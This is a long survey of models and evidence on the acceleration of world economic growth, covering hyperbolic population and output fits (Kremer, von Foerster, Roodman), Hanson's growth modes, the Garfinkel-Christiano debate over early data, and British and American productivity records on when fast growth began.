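Setting φ to 1 gives Kremer's original assumption. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more people than the last, and in this sense ideas get harder to find.

Growth can then stay constant only if population rises as fast as *A*^(1 − φ). If population grows at a steady rate *n*, the growth rate of technology settles at *n*/(1 − φ). With φ at 1/2 and population growing 1% a year, technology grows 2% a year. If population stops growing, people keep inventing, but the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. Moving more of the population into research can delay this fall but not prevent it.

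The amendment makes little difference to how well the model fits the distant past. Even if φ is zero, the growth rate of population is proportional to *p*^(2/3) instead of *p*, and the early population figures are too rough to distinguish between the two. Kremer's estimates of the exponent range from 0.9 to 1.4. Records of modern research productivity test φ more directly.

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) simulated the world economy from 25,000 BCE with φ at 1/2. He also included the share of output paid to people for their ideas through patents, prizes or patrons, which in the model equals the share of workers who look for ideas. With a constant share, the simulated economy still has thousands of years of flat incomes followed by an industrial revolution, but its population is too large throughout. Jones then let the share vary so that population matched the estimates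 exactly, and lowered productivity in periods when population had stagnated or fallen.

In this version, people in the twentieth century produce 110,000 times as many new ideas a year as people did between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE. Jones splits the increase into three factors that multiply together: 108 from the larger population, about 4 from building on earlier ideas, and 245 from better rewards for inventors. If rewards had stayed at their nineteenth-century level, the simulated take-off would have come more than 300 years later.

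Jones derived the factor of 245 by assuming that the share was 5% in the twentieth century and working out the earlier values from population growth, not from data on what inventors earned. Some of those values are hard to believe. The share is higher for 1000 to 500 BCE (0.47%) than for the nineteenth century (0.40%), and it is zero for the seventeenth century, which implies that no one had new ideas in the period when the telescope and calculus were invented. If science or schooling made researchers more productive, that would also appear in the model as better pay. The simulation is good evidence that, under Jones's assumptions, population growth leaves much of the acceleration unexplained, but weaker evidence that rewards explain the rest.

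### Recombination and schooling

An accelerating model does not need to tie invention to the number of people. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, assume that people tinker with the goods they already have and sometimes combine them into something new, as when somebody put an internal combustion engine on a glider. If *M* is the number of types of goods, the number added in each period is

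*P*[α₁*M* + α₂C(*M*, 2) + α₃C(*M*, 3) + α₄C(*M*, 4)],

where C(*M*, 2) is the number of possible pairs, C(*M*, 3) the number of threesomes, and so on. *P* and the αs set the chance that a modification or combination is worth making, with lower chances for larger combinations.

Ten goods can form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four, while a hundred can form 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million groups of four. If almost every combination is useless, there are few useful ones for a very long time, and then their number rises rapidly. Koppl and colleagues conclude that take-off was certain to come eventually, and that its arrival in eighteenth-century Britain was largely an accident. Rulers who seize inventors' property lower *P*, which delays the take-off but does not prevent it.

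The history of the threshing machine, as told in an essay from Roots of Progress, fits this picture. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, but working machines appeared only in the late 1700s, and farmers did not adopt them widely until the mid-1800s. Having more people think about threshing would not have been enough, because the machines had to be built precisely to avoid bruising the grain, and selling them widely required machine shops and railways.

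The model is very loosely tied to data. Koppl and colleagues fit it to world output since the year 1 by starting with 50 or 88 types of goods, but some foragers gathered more kinds of seeds and fruits than that before farming began, so *M* is best read as an index. They also take population from the historical record instead of explaining it, and nothing in their equation slows the explosion once it begins.

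The economists Oded Galor and David Weil published a model in 2000 that keeps Kremer's link between population and invention but adds parents' decisions about how many children to have and how much to educate them. At first, technology changes so slowly that schooling is of little use, and families who become slightly richer have more children. The growing population gradually speeds up invention. Once techniques change noticeably within a lifetime, educated people cope better with the change, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Education speeds up technological change further, and because families have fewer children, the gains raise income per person.

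Galor and Weil's model thus explains both the late rise in incomes and the slowdown in population growth, after which Kremer's simple relation no longer held. Jones observes that in their model, too, something like an industrial revolution is inevitable from the start.

### When several models fit the same curve

In these models, a long flat stretch can be followed by a steep rise without a special event near the bend. The population record is also strong evidence against a model in which technology has always improved at a constant rate, because population would then have grown exponentially.

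A good fit to the data cannot show which feedback was at work. Kremer demonstrates this by comparing his model with one in which population has no effect on invention and technology grows faster the more of it there already is, with φ at about 4. Both models produce the same relation between population and its growth rate, so he rejects the second on other evidence. If φ were 4, the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made it grow eight times as fast, which did not happen. The second model also fails to explain why isolated regions differed according to their size.

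Jones notes that his simulation has roughly as many adjustable values as observations, so it was guaranteed to match every population figure, and the match is little evidence for his model. The models differ more in what they imply about other records. Galor and Weil's model implies that schooling should rise and families shrink as technology speeds up, while Jones's implies that inventors' share of income should have risen steeply in the twentieth century.

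The population record also does not settle whether industrialisation was a break. Kremer found no statistically detectable change in the relation at 1800 when he used all his data, but he did find one when he left out the data after 1960. Statistical fits to world output are similarly sensitive to the period covered. Because most of these models reduce technology to a single number, *A*, they would fit equally well whether that number rose through steam and electricity or through thousands of small improvements.

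## World output since 10,000 BCE: steady acceleration or separate jumps

Population stopped keeping pace with technology in the twentieth century, so a single series from the first farmers to the present has to track gross world product rather than population. Some economists see one long acceleration in this series, with farming and industry as small deviations from a smooth curve. Others see a few long periods of roughly constant growth, separated by breaks.

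### How much of the series is population

Roodman (2020) built the world output series in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* by multiplying population by income per person, in 1990 dollars. His population figures up to 1400 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Most of the later ones come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who also estimated income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and after. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

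| Year | Population | Income per person | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | $400 | $1.6 billion |
| 1 CE | 168 million | $467 | $78 billion |
| 1000 | 265 million | $453 | $120 billion |
| 1500 | 438 million | $625 | $274 billion |
| 1820 | 1.04 billion | $712 | $741 billion |
| 1913 | 1.79 billion | $1,543 | $2.8 trillion |
| 2019 | 7.62 billion | $9,663 | $73.6 trillion |

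Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population in this series rises about 110-fold and income per person by just over half, so nearly all the early growth in output is population growth. The series is even less reliable between Maddison's early dates, because Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income moved in step with population. As a result, income in the series falls slightly in the fourteenth century, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

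DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, adding about $1,165 per person for each extra percentage point. Roodman objects that this relation comes from the period between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, when the Malthusian economy was already breaking down. It also poorly matches the estimates for earlier centuries that Maddison later published. DeLong's method has incomes rising by about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison has them falling slightly. DeLong also added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this out because goods had improved before 1800 too, and he could not say by how much.

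Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes McEvedy and Jones's defence of their early figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In a database for climate modellers, the uncertainty is ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000.

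### The projection for 13 November 2026

Researchers fitted accelerating curves to population long before anyone had a series for output. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and can cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. Their best-fitting formula was

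*N* = 179 billion / τ^0.99,

where *N* is population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. Halving the time left roughly doubles the population, which becomes infinite when τ reaches zero.

The fraction 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026. It was also von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a University of Illinois alumni publication, which calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. The exact day was plainly a joke, since the statistical margin was five and a half years either way, as was the remark that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Running the formula backwards gives a single human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Science News used the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

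That date has now passed. The formula did well for over thirty years. Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to that date, population was still on schedule or ahead of it. Both the formula and the actual count give about 5.6 billion for that year. But by then the formula implied growth of 3% a year, twice the actual rate. Growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, and by 2020 it had halved. For 2019 the formula gives about 23 billion people, three times the true number. The total stayed close to the curve for a quarter of a century after growth began to slow because population was ahead of the formula in the 1960s and took decades to fall behind.

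### Growth that rises with output

Roodman applied the same idea to output, whose growth slowed much less than population's. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = *sY*ᴮ + δ + random shocks,

where *Y* is world output, *s* sets the general pace of growth and δ allows for a small constant loss, such as forgotten knowledge. The number that matters most is *B*. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if it is above zero. Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

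He illustrates why growth might depend on size with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Suppose it invests enough to double all four. Output quadruples, because the economy has twice as much labour, capital and skills, and its technology gets twice as much output from each unit of them. The economy can now invest four times as much as before, so each input rises from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Conventional growth models avoid this explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much the economy produces.

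With *B* at 0.55, a tenfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Each tenfold rise therefore takes less than a third as long as the one before. Starting from growth of 3% a year, the first would take about 44 years, the next 12 and the one after that three and a half. Without shocks, and ignoring the tiny δ, the total time left to infinity is

1/(*B* × growth rate),

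which is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Counting from 2019, the last year in Roodman's data, that gives 2080.

Roodman's own median date of 2047 differs because his fitted equation gives a growth rate of about 7% for an economy as large as the world's in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. At 7.1%, the time left from 2019 is 25 years, which gives 2044, and random shocks delay the median by three years. The 2047 date therefore rests on the assumption that the recent shortfall in growth was bad luck and that growth will promptly return to the fitted curve.

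This table compares growth in Roodman's series with the rate his equation gives for the output at the start of each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Equation, at the starting output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19% | 0.32% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.52% | 0.40% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.84% | 0.56% |
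| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1950 to 1970 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 1970 to 1990 | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| 1990 to 2019 | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The equation captures the general rise, but its errors stay in the same direction for long periods. Growth was mostly slower than the equation predicts between the years 1 and 1700, faster from 1700 to 1990, and slower again since then.

The model's random shocks are meant to account for such departures. Their effects last, because an economy shrunk by a plague also grows more slowly afterwards. Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories, all starting with the output of 10,000 BCE. In half of them, output reached infinity by 1527. In a smaller set of 20, one reached infinity before 3000 BCE, while others still had not by the year 5000. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

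When he started the simulations from 2019 instead, the probability that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability holds only if the equation is correct, and the results change noticeably with the choice of data. With annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, *B* falls to 0.43 and the median date moves to 2073. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BCE to the decade-by-decade data raises *B* to 0.63 and brings the date forward to 2041. Fitting the model to population instead of output gives almost the same *B* but a date of 2175. *B* stays well above zero in every version, so the finding that growth has accelerated is much more robust than any of the dates.

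Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation leaves something out and that long-run growth is unstable, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output soared and then collapsed to almost nothing.

### Whether the nineteenth century fits the curve

If industrialisation was only a small deviation from a long-run growth curve, the earlier data should have been enough to predict roughly how large the economy would become. Roodman tested this by refitting the model for each date from 1600 onwards, using only the data before it. He then simulated growth up to that date and recorded the percentile of the simulated results at which actual output fell. If the model is right, the percentiles for the 14 dates he tested should be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

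World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the range that Roodman's model predicted from earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years included the rapid growth just before them. The results for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 were all low. One or two of the 14 results should lie above the 90th percentile by chance, but three in a row are hard to explain as luck. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

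The test is less helpful for dating the break. The 1820 result reflects growth since 1700, so at least part of the unexpected acceleration came before electric power. Growth rose to two and a half times its previous rate at 1870, and it rose by slightly larger factors at 1700 and 1950, though the low rate before 1950 partly reflects two world wars and the Depression. The series has no figures for world output between 1820 and 1870 or between 1870 and 1913, so an acceleration in 1850 or 1890 would also appear at 1870. The data therefore support a break somewhere in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, but not specifically at electrification.

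### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson let his growth modes run side by side as exponential curves. A fast-growing activity such as farming starts out too small to affect the total, and eventually outgrows everything else. He tried simply adding the curves together, and also blending them with the formula

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*),

where *x* and *y* are the old and new modes. If *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger *a* makes the change of mode more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero spreads it over a very long time.

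| Growth mode | Doubling time, added | Became largest | Doubling time, blended | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| No clear meaning | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The added version changes mode in 1730 and 1903. Hanson could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode, and thinks it appears only because plain addition cannot produce a slow enough transition. The dates are close to the arrival of steam and electricity, but this is weak evidence of a link. He prefers the blended version, in which *a* is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. In that version, industrial growth builds up so gradually that no year in the last three centuries marks a break.

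Hanson's curves fit his data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, but they have eight adjustable values to the hyperbola's three, which makes a close fit easier. The steady growth of the foraging mode depends partly on an estimate that half a million people were alive around 750,000 BCE. Roodman checked the published calculation behind that estimate and found that its inputs multiply to 9.65 million, more people than the series has in 10,000 BCE. With that correction, the foraging population would have shrunk over the period instead of doubling every 224,000 years.

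Hanson's data also rise more steeply than Roodman's in the modern period. Output grows 37-fold between 1900 and 2000 in Hanson's data, but only 33-fold between 1870 and 2000 in Roodman's, probably because Hanson used DeLong's allowance for better goods. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year. World output took 19 years to double after 2000 and showed no sign of approaching that pace.

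Hanson predicted the next mode by assuming that it would differ from industry as much as earlier modes had differed from one another. He counted the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as the mode before foraging. Each mode's doubling time was then about 150 to 240 times shorter than the last. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a world economy that doubles every one to two weeks.

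To estimate when the next mode would begin, Hanson assumed that output would double as many times under industry as it had under earlier modes. The brain mode gave a date of 2072, but the foraging and farming modes gave 1996 and 1976, which had already passed without a new mode when he made the calculation. The method rests on three ratios, one of which compares brains with economies. Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted in 1900. The added version forecast a 35-fold rise over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the blended version, which he prefers, forecast only 22-fold.

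### The dispute over the early data

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Nobody disputes that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that rise alone is enough to make an accelerating curve fit the whole series, so the earlier data provide a fairer test. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700, his estimate of *B* ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not rule out plain exponential growth (*B* = 0).

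Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration does. Farming societies grew mainly by clearing land, spreading crops and accumulating animals, while industrial ones had fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Some growth after 1500 also came from a one-time event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas. Modern countries with similar populations grow at very different rates, and some grow much faster once an obstacle such as bad government is gone. Garfinkel suspects that similar obstacles held back growth everywhere before industrialisation.

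Garfinkel also looked at studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to track regional populations. These studies tend to show bursts of growth, which the researchers link to the start of intensive farming. He thought there was about a one in three chance that such data are useless for this question, since people who change how they live may also leave behind different amounts of remains.

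In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, but still thought continuous acceleration more likely. If output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. In Roodman's series it grew only about 50-fold, and no plausible error could explain the difference. But Christiano conceded that the argument is fragile. If output only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is believable. Much of the evidence for acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions therefore depends on the estimated population in the year 1, which could be wrong by 75%.

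Christiano also argued that three separate exponentials need more adjustable values and badly fit the data after 1500, which are the best available. In those data, growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same.

How much weight to give the modern centuries depends partly on whether history is measured in years or in doublings of output. The time since 1500 is less than 5% of the years since 10,000 BCE, but it contains just over half of the doublings in Roodman's series. The recent past is therefore most of the evidence if accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings, as Christiano supposes, but only a small part of it if they are equally likely in any century.

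Roodman, who mostly sided with Christiano, objected that Garfinkel had focused on whether *B* equals one, as in Kremer's model, when the question is whether it exceeds zero. With *B* at 0.5, each doubling of output still raises the growth rate by about 40%, and output reaches infinity in finite time. Garfinkel accepted this. His own range for the years before 1700 does not settle the question, since it runs from no acceleration to nearly as much as Roodman found.

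Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as his own test suggests, but he doubted that anyone had a good theory of such episodes. Taken literally, Hanson's model implies that the industrial economy existed two million years ago and has grown at a constant rate ever since, too small to notice until recently. Episodic growth would not mean that acceleration is over, because Hanson's method predicts an even more abrupt change than the hyperbola does. Garfinkel agreed that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should probably expect a third jump at some point.

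In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, argued that feedback between population and ideas drove the acceleration until the late nineteenth century. The feedback then broke down as families in richer countries became smaller, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. If he is right, extending the old curve to 2047 assumes a feedback that stopped working more than a century ago. Davidson still judged growth of more than 30% a year by 2100 to be plausible, though far from certain, because automation might take the place of a growing population.

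## Income and productivity records: when fast growth began

The world output series has gaps of about half a century on either side of 1870, so it cannot show whether steam or electricity drove the acceleration. National records are fuller. Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, so if electrification began the great acceleration, growth in the leading economies should have been slow until then and clearly faster afterwards.

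### England before the power station

England has the longest usable record. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated its productivity since 1250 from wages and population. In their model, as in Kremer's, wages fall as more people work the same land. In its simplest version,

*W* = (1 − α)*A*(*Z*/*L*)^α,

where *W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is the fixed amount of land, *L* is the number of workers, and α measures how sharply crowding lowers wages. If population grows and wages fall by as much as α predicts, productivity has not changed. If wages fall by less, productivity must have risen.

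The Black Death of 1348 helps to measure α, which is how strongly wages fall as population grows, because it suddenly killed a large share of workers. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives α a value of 0.70. At that value, doubling the population would cut wages by 38% if productivity stayed the same. If wages held steady while the population doubled, productivity must have risen by 62%.

Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose steeply. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. After that, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would have predicted. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow at all before 1600 and has grown ever since. The date is uncertain, since the simple model gives a 60% probability that growth began before 1640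 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680.

Their estimates of later growth depend heavily on how the model treats land and capital.

| Version of the model | Growth per decade before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last version because coal made production less dependent on land. Before steam power, most energy came from animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which required land. Coal use in England and Wales rose twentyfold between 1700 and 1850. Extra workers therefore lowered wages less, so less productivity growth can explain why wages rose while the population was growing fast.

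Bouscasse and colleagues call this shift away from land "structural change" and accept that a simpler model would count it as productivity growth. The simpler model has some merit for the history of technology, since the steam engine freed production from land. Under that model, productivity growth after 1810 was about 1.5% a year instead of 0.5%. Either way, the model cannot date the second acceleration. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the date of the first change from the data but fixed the second at 1810 in advance, and their series ends in the 1860s.

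The method also assumes that wages reflected what workers produced, which is doubtful for an age of serfdom and legal limits on pay. But separate estimates, based on production records, also place the start of growth in the seventeenth century. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to these annual estimates of output per person. They found growth of 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822, and 1.03% from 1822 to 1913. They chose the break dates by eye and then checked nearby years for a better fit. When they fitted smooth curves instead, growth in total output peaked in 1857 and growth in industrial output in 1842, both well before Edison's power stations.

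### The Industrial Revolution in the national accounts

In work published between 1982 and 1992, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth in the early nineteenth century. Economic historians had once thought that growth took off dramatically in that period. The older estimates, which Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962, used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real ones. Mechanised industries were also still a small part of the economy, so even rapid progress in cotton could not raise the national average by much.

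Later research has largely confirmed the revision. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, estimated that total factor productivity grew by 0.19% a year between 1800 and 1830, compared with 1.3% in accounts from the early 1980s. Antràs and Voth (2000), in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*, used the prices of labour, land and capital instead of quantities. If wages, rents and profits all rise faster than the prices of goods, the economy must be getting more out of its inputs. They found almost no productivity growth between 1770 and 1800, and faster growth over the next thirty years. According to Crafts's *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, new evidence on employment shows that output per worker in industry grew faster than the revisers of the 1980s had believed, though still more slowly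 than earlier writers had claimed.

Crafts's figures for the whole British economy run from the first cotton mills to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis.

| Britain | Output per hour, growth per year | Total factor productivity, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1780 | −0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1780 to 1800 | 0.46% | 0.27% |
| 1800 to 1830 | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| 1830 to 1856 | 1.11% | 0.46% |
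| 1856 to 1873 | 2.06% | 1.34% |
| 1873 to 1913 | 1.06% | 0.68% |
| 1924 to 1937 | 0.70% | 0.90% |
| 1950 to 1973 | 3.74% | 2.44% |
| 1973 to 1995 | 2.18% | 1.27% |
| 1995 to 2007 | 2.08% | 1.21% |
| 2007 to 2016 | 0.07% | −0.29% |

In Britain, growth in output per hour rose about sevenfold between the first third of the nineteenth century and the years 1856 to 1873, before electric power. It then halved as the inventions of the Second Industrial Revolution arrived. Adjusting for workers' rising education and skill makes the slowdown look worse, cutting total factor productivity growth between 1873 and 1913 to 0.10% a year. The figures for hours worked before 1856 are poor, so the exact size of the early increases is uncertain, but no plausible correction would show British growth accelerating in the 1880s.

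### The case for 1870

DeLong's case for 1870 is about the whole world. In *The Hinge of Human History*, he quotes John Stuart Mill, who doubted that machines had yet "lightened the day's toil of any human being". Mill wrote this in the 1840s and left it unchanged in the 1871 edition of his textbook. Wage records mostly support his doubt. Workers in Amsterdam, Milan and Beijing seem to have earned substantially less in 1870 than 150 years earlier, while London workers perhaps earned slightly more than in 1730.

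In a Malthusian economy, however, low wages are poor evidence about technology. Bouscasse and colleagues find that English wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was rising. Mill's remark helps date when ordinary people's living standards improved, which could be long after technological progress had sped up.

The stronger part of the case is DeLong's technology index. In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, a commentary on his book about the twentieth century, the index's growth jumps at 1870 from about 0.45% a year to 2.1%. The index multiplies average income by the square root of population, so the square root could be creating the jump. This table tests that possibility, using Roodman's world output series and a world population of 1.3 billion in 1870.

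| What the index measures | Growth per year, 1820 to 1870 | 1870 to 1913 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (population ignored) | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.5-fold |
| DeLong's index (square root of population) | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.8-fold |
| Total output (population counted in full) | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.5-fold |

The acceleration appears whatever power of population the index uses. The choice of periods matters more. DeLong finds a nearly fivefold jump because his earlier period includes the slow decades before 1820 and his later period includes the very fast ones after 1950.

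The square root does affect what DeLong concludes from the jump, because it implies that technology growing at 0.45% a year brings no rise in income if population grows at 0.9%. He thinks that if the earlier pace had continued, five billion people might now be living with roughly the technology of 1895, most of them still poor. With technology growing at 2.1% a year, population would have to grow at 4.2% to cancel the gains, twice as fast as world population has ever grown. Even a gradual acceleration could therefore have raised technology growth past the point where incomes began to rise for good.

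DeLong attributes the faster growth to three developments that came together around 1870: the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and globalisation. Steam-age inventors such as Richard Arkwright and George Stephenson had each worked in one line of business, whereas Edison made invention his business. DeLong therefore treats electricity as one product of the change rather than its cause.

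Globalisation also helps to explain why the world accelerated while Britain slowed down. Average world growth can rise as more countries industrialise, even if none grows faster than the leader once did. The effects of research laboratories and corporations, by contrast, should have appeared first in the leading economies. According to figures that Crafts quotes from Moses Abramovitz and Paul David, growth in American total factor productivity did rise, from 0.4% a year between 1855 and 1890 to 1.3% between 1890 and 1905, but this was twenty years after DeLong's hinge.

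The historian Vaclav Smil bases his case for the period on the inventions themselves. In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), he argued that the years from 1867 to 1914 produced most of the technical foundations of modern life, including electricity generation, internal combustion engines and the synthesis of ammonia for fertiliser. This list dates the inventions, but productivity depends on when people put them to use.

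Joel Mokyr argues that a closer tie between science and industry distinguished these decades from earlier ones. William Perkin discovered the first successful synthetic dye by accident in 1856, while trying to make quinine. After August Kekulé worked out the structure of benzene in 1865, chemists could look for new dyes systematically. But the tie between science and industry had earlier roots. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) tracks British publications about why things work and about how to do things. Both kinds of knowledge were growing markedly faster by the middle of the eighteenth century, and practical knowledge sped up more.

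### America's fast half-century

The United States is the best place to look for the effects of electrification because it became the leading economy while it was electrifying. The economist Robert Gordon calls the hundred years after 1870 a "special century". In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he attributes it to a unique cluster of "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine.

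The table combines his figures with those in a later paper, *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018), which compares years with similar unemployment so that booms and slumps do not distort the averages.

| United States | Output per hour, growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1890 to 1920 | 1.50% |
| 1920 to 1970 | 2.82% |
| 1970 to 2006 | 1.75% |
| 2006 to 2016 | 0.97% |

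Rising education and extra capital contributed about as much to growth in 1890–1920 as in 1920–1970 and 1970–2014. The extra growth in the middle period therefore all came from total factor productivity, which grew almost three times as fast as in the other two periods.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a special century that starts in 1870. Output per hour grew more slowly between 1890 and 1920 than in the disappointing decades after 1970. The fast period began about forty years after the first power stations. Earlier economists had noticed when it started, and Solomon Fabricant wrote in 1961 that there was "little question" that productivity growth had picked up after the First World War.

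In his earlier *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870* (1999), Gordon suggested that slow growth might be normal, and that economists should be explaining the speed-up after 1913 instead of the slowdown after 1972. He called the pattern "one big wave". In *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* (2000), he traced it from a slow start between 1870 and 1891 to a peak between 1928 and 1950, and credited the spread of four great clusters of inventions. He also suggested that limits on immigration and imports raised wages for a time, which may have pushed firms to use labour more efficiently.

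The usual explanation for the long delay is that factories had to reorganise before electricity could make them much more productive. As the economic historian Paul David (1989) observed, people in 1900 could have seen dynamos everywhere "but in the economic statistics". A delay of several decades is plausible, but it makes the electrification claim harder to test. If the delay can be any length, almost any surge in productivity can be credited to some earlier invention. Supporting the claim therefore requires separate evidence that the industries and firms that adopted electricity were the ones that became more productive.

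### The 1930s

The peak of Gordon's wave includes the Great Depression. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field argued that technology advanced rapidly during those years. American private business outside farming produced about a third more in 1941 than in 1929, with hardly any more labour or capital. Field estimated that total factor productivity grew about 2.3% a year, faster than in the 1920s or in the quarter-century after the war. Unemployment was still around 10% in 1941, so idle capacity probably lowered the figure.

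Field pointed to new roads, which made trucking far more efficient, and to the growth of industrial research laboratories, especially in chemicals. By then most American factories and urban homes already had electricity. If he is right, the fastest growth came after much of the country's electrification and depended heavily on other technologies.

Gordon gives more credit to policy and war. He argues that trade unions, higher wages and shorter hours raised productivity in the 1930s, and that learning by doing in wartime factories then raised it further. The government paid for much of the new capacity, and the number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945. Crafts objects that private research, publications on new technology and investment in highways fell during the war. This objection supports Field's emphasis on the prewar years.

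Some newer estimates show a smaller surge. According to Crafts, when researchers took fuller account of workers' education and skills, estimated total factor productivity growth between 1919 and 1941 fell from 2.16% to 1.76% a year. Gordon made similar corrections in *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* and still found the fastest growth between 1928 and 1950. William Nordhaus, reviewing Gordon's book in *The New York Review of Books*, built an alternative series in which growth rises more smoothly before 1970 and does not surge in the Depression or the war. The decade of the peak is therefore open to dispute, but both series show much faster growth before 1970 than after.

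### Rich countries since 1950

Growth in Western Europe peaked later than in America. Between 1950 and 1973, output per hour grew by 3.7% a year in Britain, 4.8% in France and 5.8% in West Germany, faster than in the United States during its best half-century. Europeans were rebuilding after the war, moving workers off farms and adopting methods that American firms already used. These growth rates show how quickly a country can grow by catching up, but they are weak evidence of the pace of new invention.

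The slowdown since then has come in two stages. Growth in American output per hour fell by about a percentage point after 1970 and by almost another point after 2006. In between, it surged briefly from 1995 to 2004, while the internet was spreading. Britain's second slowdown was more severe. At the end of 2018, British output per hour was only 2% above its 2007 peak, whereas on the earlier trend it would have been 22% above.

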